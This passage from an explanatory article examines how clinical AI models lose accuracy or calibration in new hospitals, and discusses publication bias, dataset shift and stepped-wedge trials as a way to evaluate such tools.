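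Combining several record systems in training is only a partial remedy. In one study that Ploddi and colleagues review, researchers trained a model on each of five health databases, combined the models and tested them on a database that had been left out. The combination ranked patients better, but its probabilities were poor, meaning that the predicted risks did not match how often patients fell ill. The better ranking would help a doctor who uses the tool only to decide whom to see first, but the poor probabilities could mislead one who treats everyone above a fixed risk.

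### How typical these cases are

Researchers have more reason to write about a large failure than about a model that worked as expected, so we cannot estimate from published cases how often models fail in new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies from 2022 to 2025 and finds mostly small losses in performance. Outside the original hospitals, the AUC for detecting prostate cancer on scans fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the AUC for distinguishing COVID-19 from influenza fell from 0.91 to 0.90. For multiple sclerosis lesions, the AUC was 0.84 after ordinary training but 0.93 when researchers added artificial images to the training data. Six studies is a very small sample, and it may be biased in the other direction, since developers like to publish successful tests of their own products.

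A loss in performance is also hard to attribute to one cause when several things changed together. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set, most of it collected later. During those two years the virus, the treatments and the patients all changed, and vaccination began. Splitting the drop into covariate shift and concept shift would narrow the possibilities, but each of these changes could contribute to both. Chance in how the researchers divided the first set into training and test patients might also explain some of the drop, so they repeated the division 200 times.

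A hospital can get clearer evidence by introducing a tool in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics start without the tool and adopt it group by group, usually in random order. Researchers can then compare clinics with and without it in the same month, so that a wave of infections or a new treatment affects both sides. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for such a trial and does not yet report its outcome. In an earlier test on 1,092 X-rays from outside the training data, the models' AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, depending on the finding. The tool detected only 55% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

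Before the trial, the team also tried one of the models on 30 patients in real time and found no significant differences, but a sample that small could hardly have revealed a problem. Even if all 30 patients had been ill, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would have meant only three more missed cases.
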